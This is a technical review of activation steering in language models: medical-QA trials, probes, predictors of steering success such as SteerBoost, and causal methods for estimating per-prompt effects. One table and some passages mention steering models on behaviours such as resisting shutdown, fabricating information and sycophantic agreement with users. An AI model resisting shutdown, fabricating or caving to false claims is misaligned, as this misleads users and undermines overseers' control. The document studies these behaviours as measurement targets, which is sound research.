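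Risk is sometimes a better guide to benefit. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) examined five randomised trials and found that higher-risk people gained more on average in most of them, though risk left much of the variation in effects unexplained. They also found that most of the trials had too little data to estimate individual differences in benefit accurately. A team with little data on steering effects may therefore have reason to start from risk, but it should check whether higher-risk inputs benefit more from its own steering vector.

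### Twenty-nine ways to steer

Liu tested 29 steering configurations on Llama with the 1,273 MedQA test questions (1,175 for the six configurations in one family). The configurations included difference-in-means vectors, the probe's weights, steering at several layers at once, vectors taken from the end of the question, and projections onto small sets of directions. None significantly improved accuracy. In 22 configurations, accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +1.8 percentage points, and the changes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other seven significantly reduced accuracy, so the abstract's statement that all 29 had effects near zero understates the harm.

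Accuracy fell most when Liu added the component shared by the difference-in-means vectors for the separate failure types, which pointed in much the same direction. It dropped by 12.1 points, from 65.1% to 53.0%, even though the shared component points from failing activations towards correct ones. Liu suggests that this component overlaps with activity necessary for solving the question. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations also reduced accuracy, by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made little difference on average.

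Another possible reason is that detecting a property and changing it require different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions at doses that disturbed unrelated text equally. In three models, the best direction for detecting truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. This can't be the whole explanation for Liu's results, because many of the failed configurations used differences in means.

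Steering changed many answers, even though its average effect was near zero. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from Liu's percentages.

| Intervention on 1,273 questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | 125 | 279 | −12.1 points |
| Vector matched to the detected failure type | 142 | 144 | −0.2 points |
| Removing the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 | −3.6 points |
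| Trained non-linear network | 140 | 104 | +2.8 points |

The last row shows a small neural network that computes a different change for each activation, and it is separate from the 29 configurations. Its gain was statistically significant (p = 0.025), so Liu's negative result applies to adding a fixed vector, not to every way of changing activations.

Sampling noise, rather than steering, may account for many of the changed answers. Liu ran these tests at a low temperature of 0.1, and one appendix describes the output as nearly deterministic. But another appendix reports five unsteered answers to each of 397 training questions at this temperature, and 208 of the questions received both right and wrong answers. When five answers are mixed, either four or six of the ten possible pairs disagree, so two unsteered runs would disagree on 21% to 31% of the 397 questions. Steering with the matched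 vector changed the result on 22% of the test questions. Liu deliberately included many failures among the 397 questions, so unsteered runs probably disagree less often on the test set, but noise could still explain much of the change.

The low temperature is a further problem because, as Liu notes, the model answered most of the overthinking questions correctly at 0.1, leaving few of the target failures to correct. Steering did no better in a smaller test at 0.8, the temperature that had produced the failures, where it reduced accuracy by 6.7 points on 300 questions.

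Noise also makes the average rates of correction and damage a misleading guide to which questions to steer. The matched vector corrected 32% of the wrong answers and spoiled 17.4% of the right ones. If these rates applied to every question, steering would help wherever the baseline risk exceeded 0.174 / (0.32 + 0.174), or about 35%. But if steering did nothing and the second run were just a new draw, c(x) would be 1 − r(x), d(x) would be r(x), and τ(x) would be zero at every level of risk.

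### The correlation of −0.002

Liu reports a correlation of −0.002 (p = 0.97) between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering on each question. This appears to be direct evidence that predicted failure gives no information about benefit, but Liu does not explain how the per-question effect was calculated, or which probe and steering vector were used. The correlation and its p-value imply a sample of a few hundred questions, not the full 1,273. With 350 questions, for example, the 95% margin of error on the correlation would be about ±0.1.

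If each effect came from one steered and one unsteered run, noise would also have shrunk the correlation. If only a tenth of the variance in the measured effects reflected true differences between questions, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.3 × √0.1, or about 0.09, which could easily go undetected in a sample of that size. If steering helps most at intermediate risk, as in the log-odds example, the linear correlation can be zero even though risk predicts the effect well.

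A bias in the other direction is also possible. If the probe reads the same unsteered response that serves as the baseline, it may flag responses that were wrong by chance, and those questions would tend to improve on a second run, with or without steering. A better test would take the probe's score from one unsteered run, use fresh runs with several draws per condition to measure the effects, and compare the average effect across low, middle and high scores.

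Liu also tried steering only when a probe predicted a low chance of a correct answer, checking at every token. On 300 questions, steering all the time lowered accuracy by 8 points, while the four gated versions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.7 points, none of them significantly. The gates were not very selective, since the probe put the chance of a correct answer below 50% at 93% of tokens, and even a stricter threshold of 30% led to steering at 61%. The probe was trained on finished responses, so its scores partway through a response were poorly calibrated.

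### Missed emergencies

A stronger probe does not solve the problem by itself. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 short patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard that called for action. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards.

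The researchers tried to get the models to detect the hazards they had missed. In Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through named medical concepts, they changed the concepts most associated with the hazard. In Qwen, they clamped features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate components. They also added two vectors at neighbouring layers, each pointing from the average activations for missed hazards to those for detected ones.

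| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
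| Qwen: layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Qwen: layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

In Steerling, changing random concepts corrected at least as many misses as changing the relevant ones, so general disturbance probably caused those corrections. The strong vectors in Qwen did better than a random vector at strength 5, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time for the random comparison at strength 10. Steering with the autoencoder features changed nothing, which they attribute to later layers compensating for the intervention. A fault in the code that applies the intervention would produce the same result. Liu checked for such a fault by using the same code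 to change how often the model refused borderline requests, which worked.

The gain of 15 detections is hard to interpret, partly because Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same hazards on which they tested it. They also give no count of false alarms under steering in the main text, and a vector that made the model call everything urgent would correct misses too. They used a keyword search to decide whether an answer had flagged the hazard. A refined search raised the unsteered detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards had been detected but described in different words. Some of the corrections under steering could therefore be changes in phrasing.

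### Failures that steering can correct

Predicted failure is a much better guide to which inputs to steer when almost all failures respond to steering. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would stick to a patient's record while the user repeatedly insisted on a false claim. The system steers when detectors find a false claim or pressure in the latest message. Without steering, MedGemma-1.5-4B gave in to the user in 570 of 600 conversations. Steering made it hold out longer in 551 conversations and give in earlier in 12. For Gemma-3-12B, those numbers were 487 and 48. When failures are this common and steering helps this often, selecting inputs by predicted failure or by predicted benefit leads to nearly the same choices.

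Tripathi and colleagues also trained a classifier on activations from the unsteered model to distinguish conversations that steering harmed from those it rescued. It reached an AUROC of about 0.71 for MedGemma and 0.72 for Gemma. This is closer to predicting τ(x) than a failure probe is, because the classifier learns from the direction of the effect. However, it leaves out conversations where steering made no difference, and the MedGemma figure is based on only 12 conversations that steering harmed.

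Sadeghi and Becker found that steering had very different effects on failures that would receive the same risk score. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma factual questions and steered them towards saying that they did not know. They compared two groups of wrong answers, both from questions on which the model had given no correct answer in six attempts. In one group the model was confident, repeating the same wrong answer in at least four of five samples. In the other it was uncertain, giving the same wrong answer at most twice. Steering raised the share of "don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points respectively on the uncertain errors, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points on the confident ones.

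### Withholding an answer

There is one intervention for which predicting failure is enough. If the system withholds an answer, the outcome is known in advance, so only the outcome without the intervention has to be predicted. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one −k, and no answer 0. The effect of withholding is then:

effect of withholding = k × r(x) − (1 − r(x))

This rises with the baseline risk, so the riskiest answers are always the best ones to withhold.

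Liu's probe for whether a finished answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best of five simple uncertainty measures. Withholding the 40% of answers that the probe rated least likely to be correct raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. The model's stated confidence ranked the answers about as well (AUROC 0.635), but the prompt that asked for it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

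Liu's figures imply that about 59% of the withheld answers were right, so withholding that many is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. It may well be worthwhile in medicine, especially if a doctor reviews the withheld cases. Basu and colleagues propose a similar use for their much stronger probe, as an independent monitor that sends likely misses to a person instead of trying to steer the model into correcting them.

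## Predicting steering success from early tokens and from activation geometry

Two lines of work from 2026 examine the steered model, whereas failure predictors take no account of the steering vector. One predicts the result of steering from the first few tokens of the steered answer. The other uses activation geometry, the position of activations relative to the steering vector, to judge whether a finished answer shows the intended behaviour. Both assess the outcome with steering, Y(1). Whether they also estimate the effect of steering depends on how they treat the outcome without it, Y(0).

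### A dataset of 1.42 million steered answers

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASTEER, a dataset built by steering three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B) towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts. The prompts are everyday requests, such as asking how to make chocolate chip cookies. A third of the concepts concern surface form, such as using emojis, and a third concern manner, such as including a warning. The rest concern persona, topic or overall framing, such as answering like a lawyer.

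For each concept, the researchers made a difference-in-means vector and a probe vector from 50 texts with the concept and 50 without it. They ran the first kind at 45 strengths and the second at 18, which comes to 1.42 million answers over the three models. A language model, GPT-5-nano, gave each answer one of three labels:

- Understeer means that the answer is coherent but lacks the concept.
- Success means that the answer is coherent and contains the concept.
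- Oversteer means that the answer no longer responds coherently to the prompt.

Three people labelled 600 of the answers to check the automatic labels. Their labels agreed with the automatic ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

As the strength increased, understeering became rarer and oversteering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. Across all strengths, 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. Surface form was the hardest to steer. With difference-in-means vectors on Gemma, for example, 12% of attempts to steer surface form succeeded, compared with 30% for manner and 27% for the broadest concepts.

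The range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and less between prompts. As with the behaviour datasets, a CATE describes only the variation between prompts.

### From a few tokens to a prediction

Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier, SteerBoost, to predict the label without generating the whole answer. It gets its features in three steps:

1. The model writes the first few tokens of its answer with steering, and the researchers record the steered activations, h̃.
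2. They attach those tokens to the prompt and pass the whole sequence through the model once without steering, which gives the unsteered activations, h.
3. They compare h̃ with h at the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens, and at seven layers from the steered layer to 15 layers beyond it.

Both passes process the same text, so any difference between h̃ and h comes from the steering vector. If the unsteered model had generated its own opening, the difference would also reflect the different wording.

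The two most informative features are cosine similarities with the steering vector v:

steering affinity = cos(h̃, v)

deviation alignment = cos(h̃ − h, v)

The first feature measures how closely the steered activation points along the steering vector. The second measures how much of the change from steering still points that way after later layers process it. Other features record the size of the change and how these quantities vary from token to token. The last two are the length of the steering vector and the steering strength.

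The classifier is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 120 concepts and held out 30 others. They also held out some prompts for each of the 120 training concepts.

The predictions were scored by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 score combines precision (the share of predictions of that label that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds). Random guessing would score about 0.3. For difference-in-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on familiar concepts. On unseen concepts, it scored 0.69 to 0.72 in the detailed results, which the paper summarizes as about 0.72. Outcomes were harder to predict for probe vectors, with scores of 0.68 to 0.74 on familiar concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen ones.

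SteerBoost detected 87% to 93% of the oversteered answers, probably because excessive steering distorts the activations in obvious ways. Its most common serious mistake was labeling successes as understeered, which it did for 20% to 37% of them. A steering policy based on these predictions would therefore miss many attempts that would have worked.

A linear classifier on a single steered activation is simpler than SteerBoost and did about as well on familiar concepts when the researchers picked the best token and layer. On unseen concepts, its score fell by 9 to 13 points. SteerBoost's features probably carry over better because they describe how a vector disturbs the activations, regardless of the concept it represents.

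### How much of the prediction depends on the prompt

Fan and colleagues also retrained the classifier on each group of features separately. The results for the vector's length and the steering strength are informative because neither number depends on the prompt.

| Vector and model | Familiar concepts: all features | Familiar concepts: length and strength only | Unseen concepts: all features | Unseen concepts: length and strength only |
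|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, Qwen | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Difference-in-means, Gemma | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means, Llama | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Probe, Qwen | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Probe, Gemma | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Probe, Llama | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The vector's length differs from concept to concept, so the trees can use it to identify each vector seen in training and learn which strengths suit it. On Llama, a classifier using only this information nearly matched the full classifier for difference-in-means vectors and outperformed it for probe vectors. A high score on concepts seen in training is therefore weak evidence that SteerBoost can predict which prompts will benefit from a given vector at a given strength.

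On unseen concepts, the full set of features added between 8 and 17 points. Even this gain does not necessarily come from differences between prompts, because the activations also show how strongly a given vector affects the model. That information would improve prediction even if every prompt reacted in the same way.

One could separate the two by fixing the vector and the strength and checking whether the predictions still rank the prompts correctly. The reported scores instead pool all vectors and strengths. This test would be imprecise for any single vector, because each concept has only 50 prompts and only some of those are held out, but averaging over many vectors would help.

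### Searching for a strength

SteerBoost is mainly useful in practice for choosing a steering strength for each prompt. The researchers score all the candidate strengths from short steered openings. They then generate full answers at the most promising strengths, one at a time, until the judge model classifies one as successful or they reach a limit.

With a limit of 20 full answers, SteerBoost's search succeeded about 98% as often as trying every steering strength, and it generated about 11% as many tokens. A fairer baseline is a search that starts at the lowest strength and stops at the first success, and SteerBoost used about 40% as many tokens as that.

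The 98% is the success rate of a search that may make up to 20 attempts and needs a judge to recognise the successful one. A system that can send only one answer without checking it would have to rely on the classifier's first choice, and would do worse.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose no steering strength works for some prompt and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed answers. If its errors are independent, 45 attempts will produce at least one false success about 60% of the time. These errors would inflate the success rate of the exhaustive search and, to a lesser extent, the guided search.

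### When a success is a benefit

Count a successful answer as 1 and any other answer as 0. The CATE is then a difference between two probabilities:

τ(x) = p₁(x) − p₀(x)

Here p₁(x) is the chance of success with steering, and p₀(x) is the chance without it. SteerBoost predicts only p₁(x), which can be high even when steering makes no difference because the prompt would have succeeded anyway.

Fan and colleagues avoid this problem in their data by dropping every pair of prompt and concept for which the unsteered answer was already a success. For example, a request to summarise an academic paper may get a formal answer without any steering towards formality. In the pairs that remain, Y(0) is 0, so every success is a gain. (If the model samples its text, a few of these pairs would have succeeded on another unsteered draw, so some of the gains are luck.)

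The remaining pairs also show one kind of harm. If the unsteered answer was coherent, an oversteered answer is worse than no steering at all. Let a success be worth 1, a coherent answer without the concept 0, and an incoherent answer −k. The expected effect of steering is then:

expected effect = P(success) − k × P(oversteer)

SteerBoost outputs a score for both labels, but these scores can't go directly into the formula. The researchers gave rare labels more weight in training so that the classifier wouldn't neglect them, which inflates those labels' scores. If an attempt's true chances matched the overall frequencies of the three labels, a classifier trained this way would score each label at about one third, although only 11% to 23% of attempts succeed. The scores may still rank strengths correctly, but estimating the effect requires recalibrated probabilities.

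Harm to the dropped pairs remains invisible. In those pairs Y(0) is 1, so steering can only preserve the success or spoil it. Take an invented example in which an operator wants formal answers to 100 prompts:

| Prompts | Success without steering | Success with steering | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 that already get formal answers | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| 70 that do not | 0 | 14 | +14 |
| All 100 | 30 | 38 | +8 |

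Dropping the first row makes steering appear to gain 14 successes and lose none. A predictor of steered success trained on all 100 prompts would have a different fault. It would rank the first group highest because 80% of that group's answers succeed under steering, even though this is the only group in which steering does net harm.

### Covariates measured after steering begins

Another problem is that SteerBoost's features come from text the model has already begun to write under steering, while the CATE is normally defined on covariates fixed before treatment. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that conditioning on later variables can remove part of the effect. In the extreme case, comparing treated and untreated units with the same observed outcome always gives a difference of zero.

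The opening words of an answer can cause the same problem. Suppose a vector raises the share of answers that begin with "Actually" from 20% to 60%. Answers that begin this way are accurate 90% of the time and other answers 40% of the time, whether or not the model is steered. Steering therefore raises overall accuracy from 50% to 70%. But an analyst who compares steered and unsteered answers with the same opening will find no effect, because the vector affects accuracy only by changing the opening.

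Early tokens can still be used as covariates. Each prompt has two potential openings, M(1) with steering and M(0) without it. *Fully Latent Principal Stratification With Measurement Models* (2023) points out that the value under treatment is defined for every subject, including those never treated, so it can serve as a baseline covariate that is missing for the untreated. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly uses the pair M(1) and M(0) to define hidden groups of subjects, whose treatment effects may differ.

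In medicine, these groups can't be observed directly. *Identifying Principal Stratum Causal Effects Conditional on a Post-treatment Intermediate Response* (2021) deals with trials in which doctors record an early response to treatment before the long-term outcome. They see each patient's early response under only one treatment. Patients who respond well to the new drug may differ from those who respond well to the old one, so comparing the two groups of responders can mislead.

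With a language model, an experimenter can generate the steered opening for every prompt, compute the features from it, and discard it if they decide not to steer. This makes M(1) available for all prompts and takes only a few tokens per prompt. SteerBoost's strength search works this way, computing the features for every candidate strength before choosing one. A steering policy can therefore legitimately use these features, provided that the system can spare the tokens for a trial opening.

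They are not legitimate if they come from a log in which each prompt was run only with steering or only without it. Matching the steered openings of some prompts to the unsteered openings of others recreates the "Actually" problem.

The trial opening is sampled, so it is only one of many the model might have written. A prediction from it applies to answers that continue from that opening, while the per-input effect averages over answers from all possible openings. An unusually favorable opening can therefore make a prompt look easier to steer than it is. Sampling several trial openings per prompt would reduce this error but take proportionally more compute.

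### Separation along the steering vector

The geometric measures start from the two sets of training activations whose averages define the steering vector v. Let μ be the midpoint between those averages. Any activation a then has a position along this line:

κ = 2 × (a − μ) · v / |v|²

The scaling puts the average with the behaviour at κ = +1 and the average without it at κ = −1. The discriminability index d′ measures how well the two sets of training activations separate along the line:

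d′ = |mean of κ with − mean of κ without| / √[(variance of κ with + variance of κ without) / 2]

The numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on how widely each set spreads around its own average. A typical standard deviation of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1.

Braun used d′ to explain why some datasets are easier to steer than others. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used it to choose which layer to steer. They tested five behaviours on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, at 22 layers and five strengths. Testing only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 steered runs instead of 110, and recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended text, the median was between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the training activations.

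Other measures can also predict whether a vector will work before anyone uses it:

- Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared the squared length of the vector with the spread of the training activations. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In simulated data with a known true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the vector had recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), which may explain why it predicts success.
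- Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers and counted how often it already produced the right next token. Over 24 families of simple concepts, the peak of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering.
- Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied individual sparse autoencoder features. Those with many others pointing in similar directions tended to need less strength to raise a model's refusal rate, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546.

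Unlike SteerBoost's features, all of these measures are available before steering. But like d′, each gives a single value for a whole vector, layer or feature, so it can't identify which inputs are anti-steerable.

### The position of a finished answer

The position κ varies from answer to answer. Braun suggested that a positive κ could indicate that the model is showing the behaviour, as long as the vector captures the behaviour well and the model represents it along a straight line. Hundia and colleagues tested this by steering the model at the layer with the highest d′ and generating an answer. They then passed the finished text through the model again without steering, computed κ, and predicted that the behaviour was present if κ was positive.

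The Matthews correlation coefficient measured how well the predictions matched the true labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The multiple-choice results fell into two distinct groups.

| Behaviour | Highest d′ in the three models | Agreement in the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring quick rewards | 7.6 to 10.0 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Accepting correction | 5.0 to 6.0 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
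| Fabricating information | 5.0 to 6.0 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Resisting shutdown | 1.7 to 1.9 | 0.22 to 0.30 |
| Agreeing with the user | 2.0 to 2.5 | −0.07 to 0.11 |

(In one model, every steered answer accepted correction, which leaves the coefficient undefined. The table uses the accuracy, 1.00, in its place.)

An earlier workshop version by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, *Predictable Steering*, covered multiple-choice questions on one model and concluded that κ could assess individual answers when d′ is high. The larger study found that this does not hold for open-ended text. The researchers built vectors from three kinds of training activation: the average over the whole response, its last token, and the last token before the response begins. Testing these on five behaviours and three models gave 45 results. The coefficient was undefined in 12 of them because all the steered responses showed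 the behaviour. Of the other 33, only two exceeded 0.36. With about 30 test prompts, chance alone would put one or two of 33 results outside the range −0.36 to 0.36.

A high d′ did not help in this setting. κ failed for vectors built from the last token before the response, even though their d′ values reached up to 29.3. The training activations for these vectors came from prompts with opposite system instructions, such as always preferring immediate rewards or always preferring delayed ones. The two sets of activations separate easily because the instructions differ, but that separation need not resemble the difference between two finished answers.

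The cut-off at zero may account for some of the failures. Eight of the 33 coefficients were exactly 0.00, the usual value when all the predictions are the same. In those cases κ might still separate the answers correctly at another cut-off, but finding it would require labelled answers.

### Diagnosis, forecast and effect

In the multiple-choice test, where κ works perfectly, it shows whether the letter the model has already chosen fits the behaviour. κ can therefore grade an answer without a judge, but it comes too late to forecast the answer or help decide whether to steer it. A system could still use κ to reject the answer and try again.

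κ also does not measure the effect of steering, because this test counts any steered answer that shows the behaviour as a success. Llama accepted correction in 86% of the multiple-choice questions without steering and in 100% with it, so most of the successes would have happened anyway. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ lowered the rate at which Llama agreed with the user from 86% to 82%, but most of the answers still counted as successes.

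Where κ is reliable, an experimenter could still use it to estimate the per-input effect from paired runs without labels, by computing κ for the steered and unsteered answers, converting each value to a yes or no, and subtracting. The experimenter would first need to check the agreement on unsteered answers as well, because a grader that errs differently in the two conditions would bias the difference.

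### What a predictor before treatment would need

A predictor used before generation begins, to decide whether to steer, has only the prompt, the unsteered activations at its last token, the properties of the vector, and the steering strength as inputs. Combinations of these may be the most useful. For example, the cosine similarity between v and the unsteered activation at the end of the prompt is a pre-treatment version of SteerBoost's steering affinity. It varies between prompts and has the same meaning for every vector, so a model could be trained on many vectors at once. Hundia and colleagues did not test κ at this position because they argued that the last prompt token carries no information about which behaviour will follow. This is an assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it, because the classifier described earlier used activations from the unsteered model to identify conversations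 that steering harmed or rescued.

Predictors should estimate the difference between the steered and unsteered outcomes on every prompt. ASTEER already includes unsteered answers, so restoring the dropped pairs would supply the missing cases where the unsteered answer succeeds and steering could make it fail. The three labels should stay separate until someone decides how bad an incoherent answer is compared with a missing concept.

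The predictor should also beat a baseline that uses only the vector and the strength. The results for length and strength show that such a baseline can score well even though, for a given vector and strength, it makes the same prediction for every prompt. The predictor's advantage should hold on new prompts with the vector and strength fixed, because a steering policy operates under those conditions once the operator has chosen both.

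If the pre-treatment features are too weak, a short steered trial is a reasonable compromise. Fan and colleagues found that, for difference-in-means vectors, the first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of SteerBoost's feature importance, so the trial could be very short. The system would still need an estimate of p₀(x), perhaps from a second classifier trained on unsteered answers, to turn predicted success into predicted benefit.

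## Estimating effects when each prompt was run only one way: language-model routing

A deployed system's log usually contains only one outcome for each prompt, either with steering or without it. Which one often depends on a gate, a rule that switches steering on for some prompts.

Gates tend to steer the prompts that look likely to go wrong, which confounds the comparison with the rest. Suppose that a gate handled 2,000 prompts, half of them hard and half easy, and chose at random among prompts of equal difficulty:

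| Prompts | Steered | Success with steering | Not steered | Success without steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 900 | 40% | 100 | 30% | +10 points |
| Easy | 100 | 85% | 900 | 80% | +5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 44.5% | 1,000 | 75% | −30.5 points |

Steering helped both kinds of prompt, but the raw comparison in the last row shows a loss of 30.5 points. The steered prompts gained 9.5 points on average. Without steering, they would have succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 75% for the prompts the gate left alone. The raw comparison includes that 40-point gap, so it comes to 9.5 − 40 = −30.5.

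To adjust for difficulty, the analyst compares prompts within each row and averages the two differences, weighting each by its row's share of the prompts. Each row has half of the prompts, so the average effect is (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 points.

Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer. It divides each success by the probability that its prompt would be assigned the condition it received. The weighted steered successes add up to 360 / 0.9 + 85 / 0.1 = 1,250, or 62.5% of the 2,000 prompts. The weighted unsteered successes add up to 30 / 0.1 + 720 / 0.9 = 1,100, or 55%. The difference is 7.5 points.

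The published work on this problem concerns routers, which choose the language model that answers each query. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a router sends harder queries to a larger model, the larger model can look worse in the logs.

### One model or two

Subtracting averages is enough when there are only two kinds of prompt. But real prompts have embeddings or activations with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and hardly any two are alike, so the analyst needs a regression. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) uses the name meta-learner for a procedure that turns any ordinary prediction method into an estimator of the CATE.

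The S-learner fits a single model μ(x, a) to all the outcomes, treating steering as one more input. It then changes that input from 0 to 1 and takes the difference:

τ(x) = μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)

The T-learner fits two models, μ₁ to the steered prompts and μ₀ to the unsteered ones:

τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

An S-learner can easily miss differences in the effect between prompts. If the model is linear and has no interaction terms, it estimates the same effect for every prompt. If it penalises complexity, it may drop the steering input, since that is one column among thousands.

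The T-learner tends to find differences that do not exist, because it fits two models separately and their errors do not cancel. In an example from Künzel and colleagues, the treatment raises everyone's outcome by 1, but only ten people receive it. An analyst would sensibly fit a straight line to those ten and a more flexible curve with jumps to the large untreated group. The estimated effect then has jumps that come only from the untreated curve.

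A simulation in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) closely resembles the steering gate above. The chance of treatment is 0.1 on one side of the covariate range and 0.9 on the other, and the treatment has no effect. The outcome follows a jagged curve, which the T-learner estimates badly wherever the treated or untreated group is small, so its estimated effect rises and falls. Over 500 simulated datasets, the squared bias of a doubly robust estimator was about a hundredth of the T-learner's.

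Künzel and colleagues proposed the X-learner for groups of very different sizes. It starts with the same two models and uses them to fill in each unit's missing outcome. For a steered prompt the imputed effect is Y − μ₀(x), and for an unsteered prompt it is μ₁(x) − Y. The analyst regresses each set of imputed effects on the covariates and averages the two results, weighted by the propensity:

τ(x) = e(x) τ₀(x) + (1 − e(x)) τ₁(x)

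τ₁ comes from the steered prompts and τ₀ from the unsteered ones. If a gate steers only 2% of prompts, τ₁ gets nearly all the weight, which makes sense because its imputed effects rely on the well-estimated μ₀. In the paper's simulations, the X-learner did well overall, but no meta-learner was best in all of them.

### The R-learner

Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, start from the average outcome among prompts with covariates x, steered and unsteered together. Call it m(x). It equals μ₀(x) + e(x)τ(x), since a share e(x) of these prompts received the effect. Subtracting it from an individual outcome leaves a formula first used by the econometrician Robinson in 1988:

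Y − m(x) = (A − e(x)) τ(x) + noise

The left side is how much better the prompt did than similar prompts usually do. On the right, A − e(x) is how much more steering it received than similar prompts usually receive. The R-learner estimates m and e with any prediction method, then chooses the function τ that makes this squared error as small as possible on average:

[(Y − m(x)) − (A − e(x)) τ(x)]²

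For the hard prompts, e is 0.9 and m is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 30% = 39%. The steered prompts did 1 point better than m and received 0.1 more steering than expected, so the estimated effect is 1 / 0.1 = 10 points. The unsteered prompts did 9 points worse and received 0.9 less, which also gives 10 points. The same calculation for the easy prompts gives 5 points.

The squared error gives little weight to prompts that the gate almost always or almost never steers. A prompt's average weight is proportional to e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is 0.25 when the gate steers half the time and 0.0099 when it steers 99% of the time.

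Nie and Wager illustrate the need for adjustment with a study of phone calls urging people to vote. About 59,000 of nearly 1.9 million people were assigned a call, and the chance of being assigned one varied from group to group. Ignoring this variation gives an estimated gain in turnout of 4 percentage points, whereas a proper analysis puts any effect below 1 point.

### The DR-learner

The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, computes a stand-in for each prompt's unknown effect, called a pseudo-outcome, and regresses it on the covariates. Kennedy defines it as:

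pseudo-outcome = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + (A − e(x)) (Y − μ_A(x)) / [e(x)(1 − e(x))]

The first two terms are the T-learner's estimate. The last term corrects that estimate using the gap between the prompt's actual outcome and μ_A, the predicted outcome under the condition it received (μ₁ if the prompt was steered, μ₀ if not).

A single pseudo-outcome can be far from any possible effect. For a hard prompt that succeeded with steering, it is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.09, or about 0.77. For a hard prompt that succeeded without steering, it is 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.09 = −6.9, and for one that failed without steering, it is 3.1. The last two values are large in magnitude because each unsteered hard prompt is weighted to represent ten hard prompts. The pseudo-outcomes still average 0.10 in both groups, so the regression recovers the correct effect, but the estimate is very noisy if unsteered hard prompts are scarce.

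### When one component is wrong

The formula is called "doubly robust" because its estimates are right on average if either the propensity or the outcome model is right. The next table shows the formula's average pseudo-outcome for each kind of prompt in the invented log. The wrong propensity is 0.5 for every prompt. The wrong outcome model ignores difficulty and predicts 44.5% for every steered prompt and 75% for every unsteered one.

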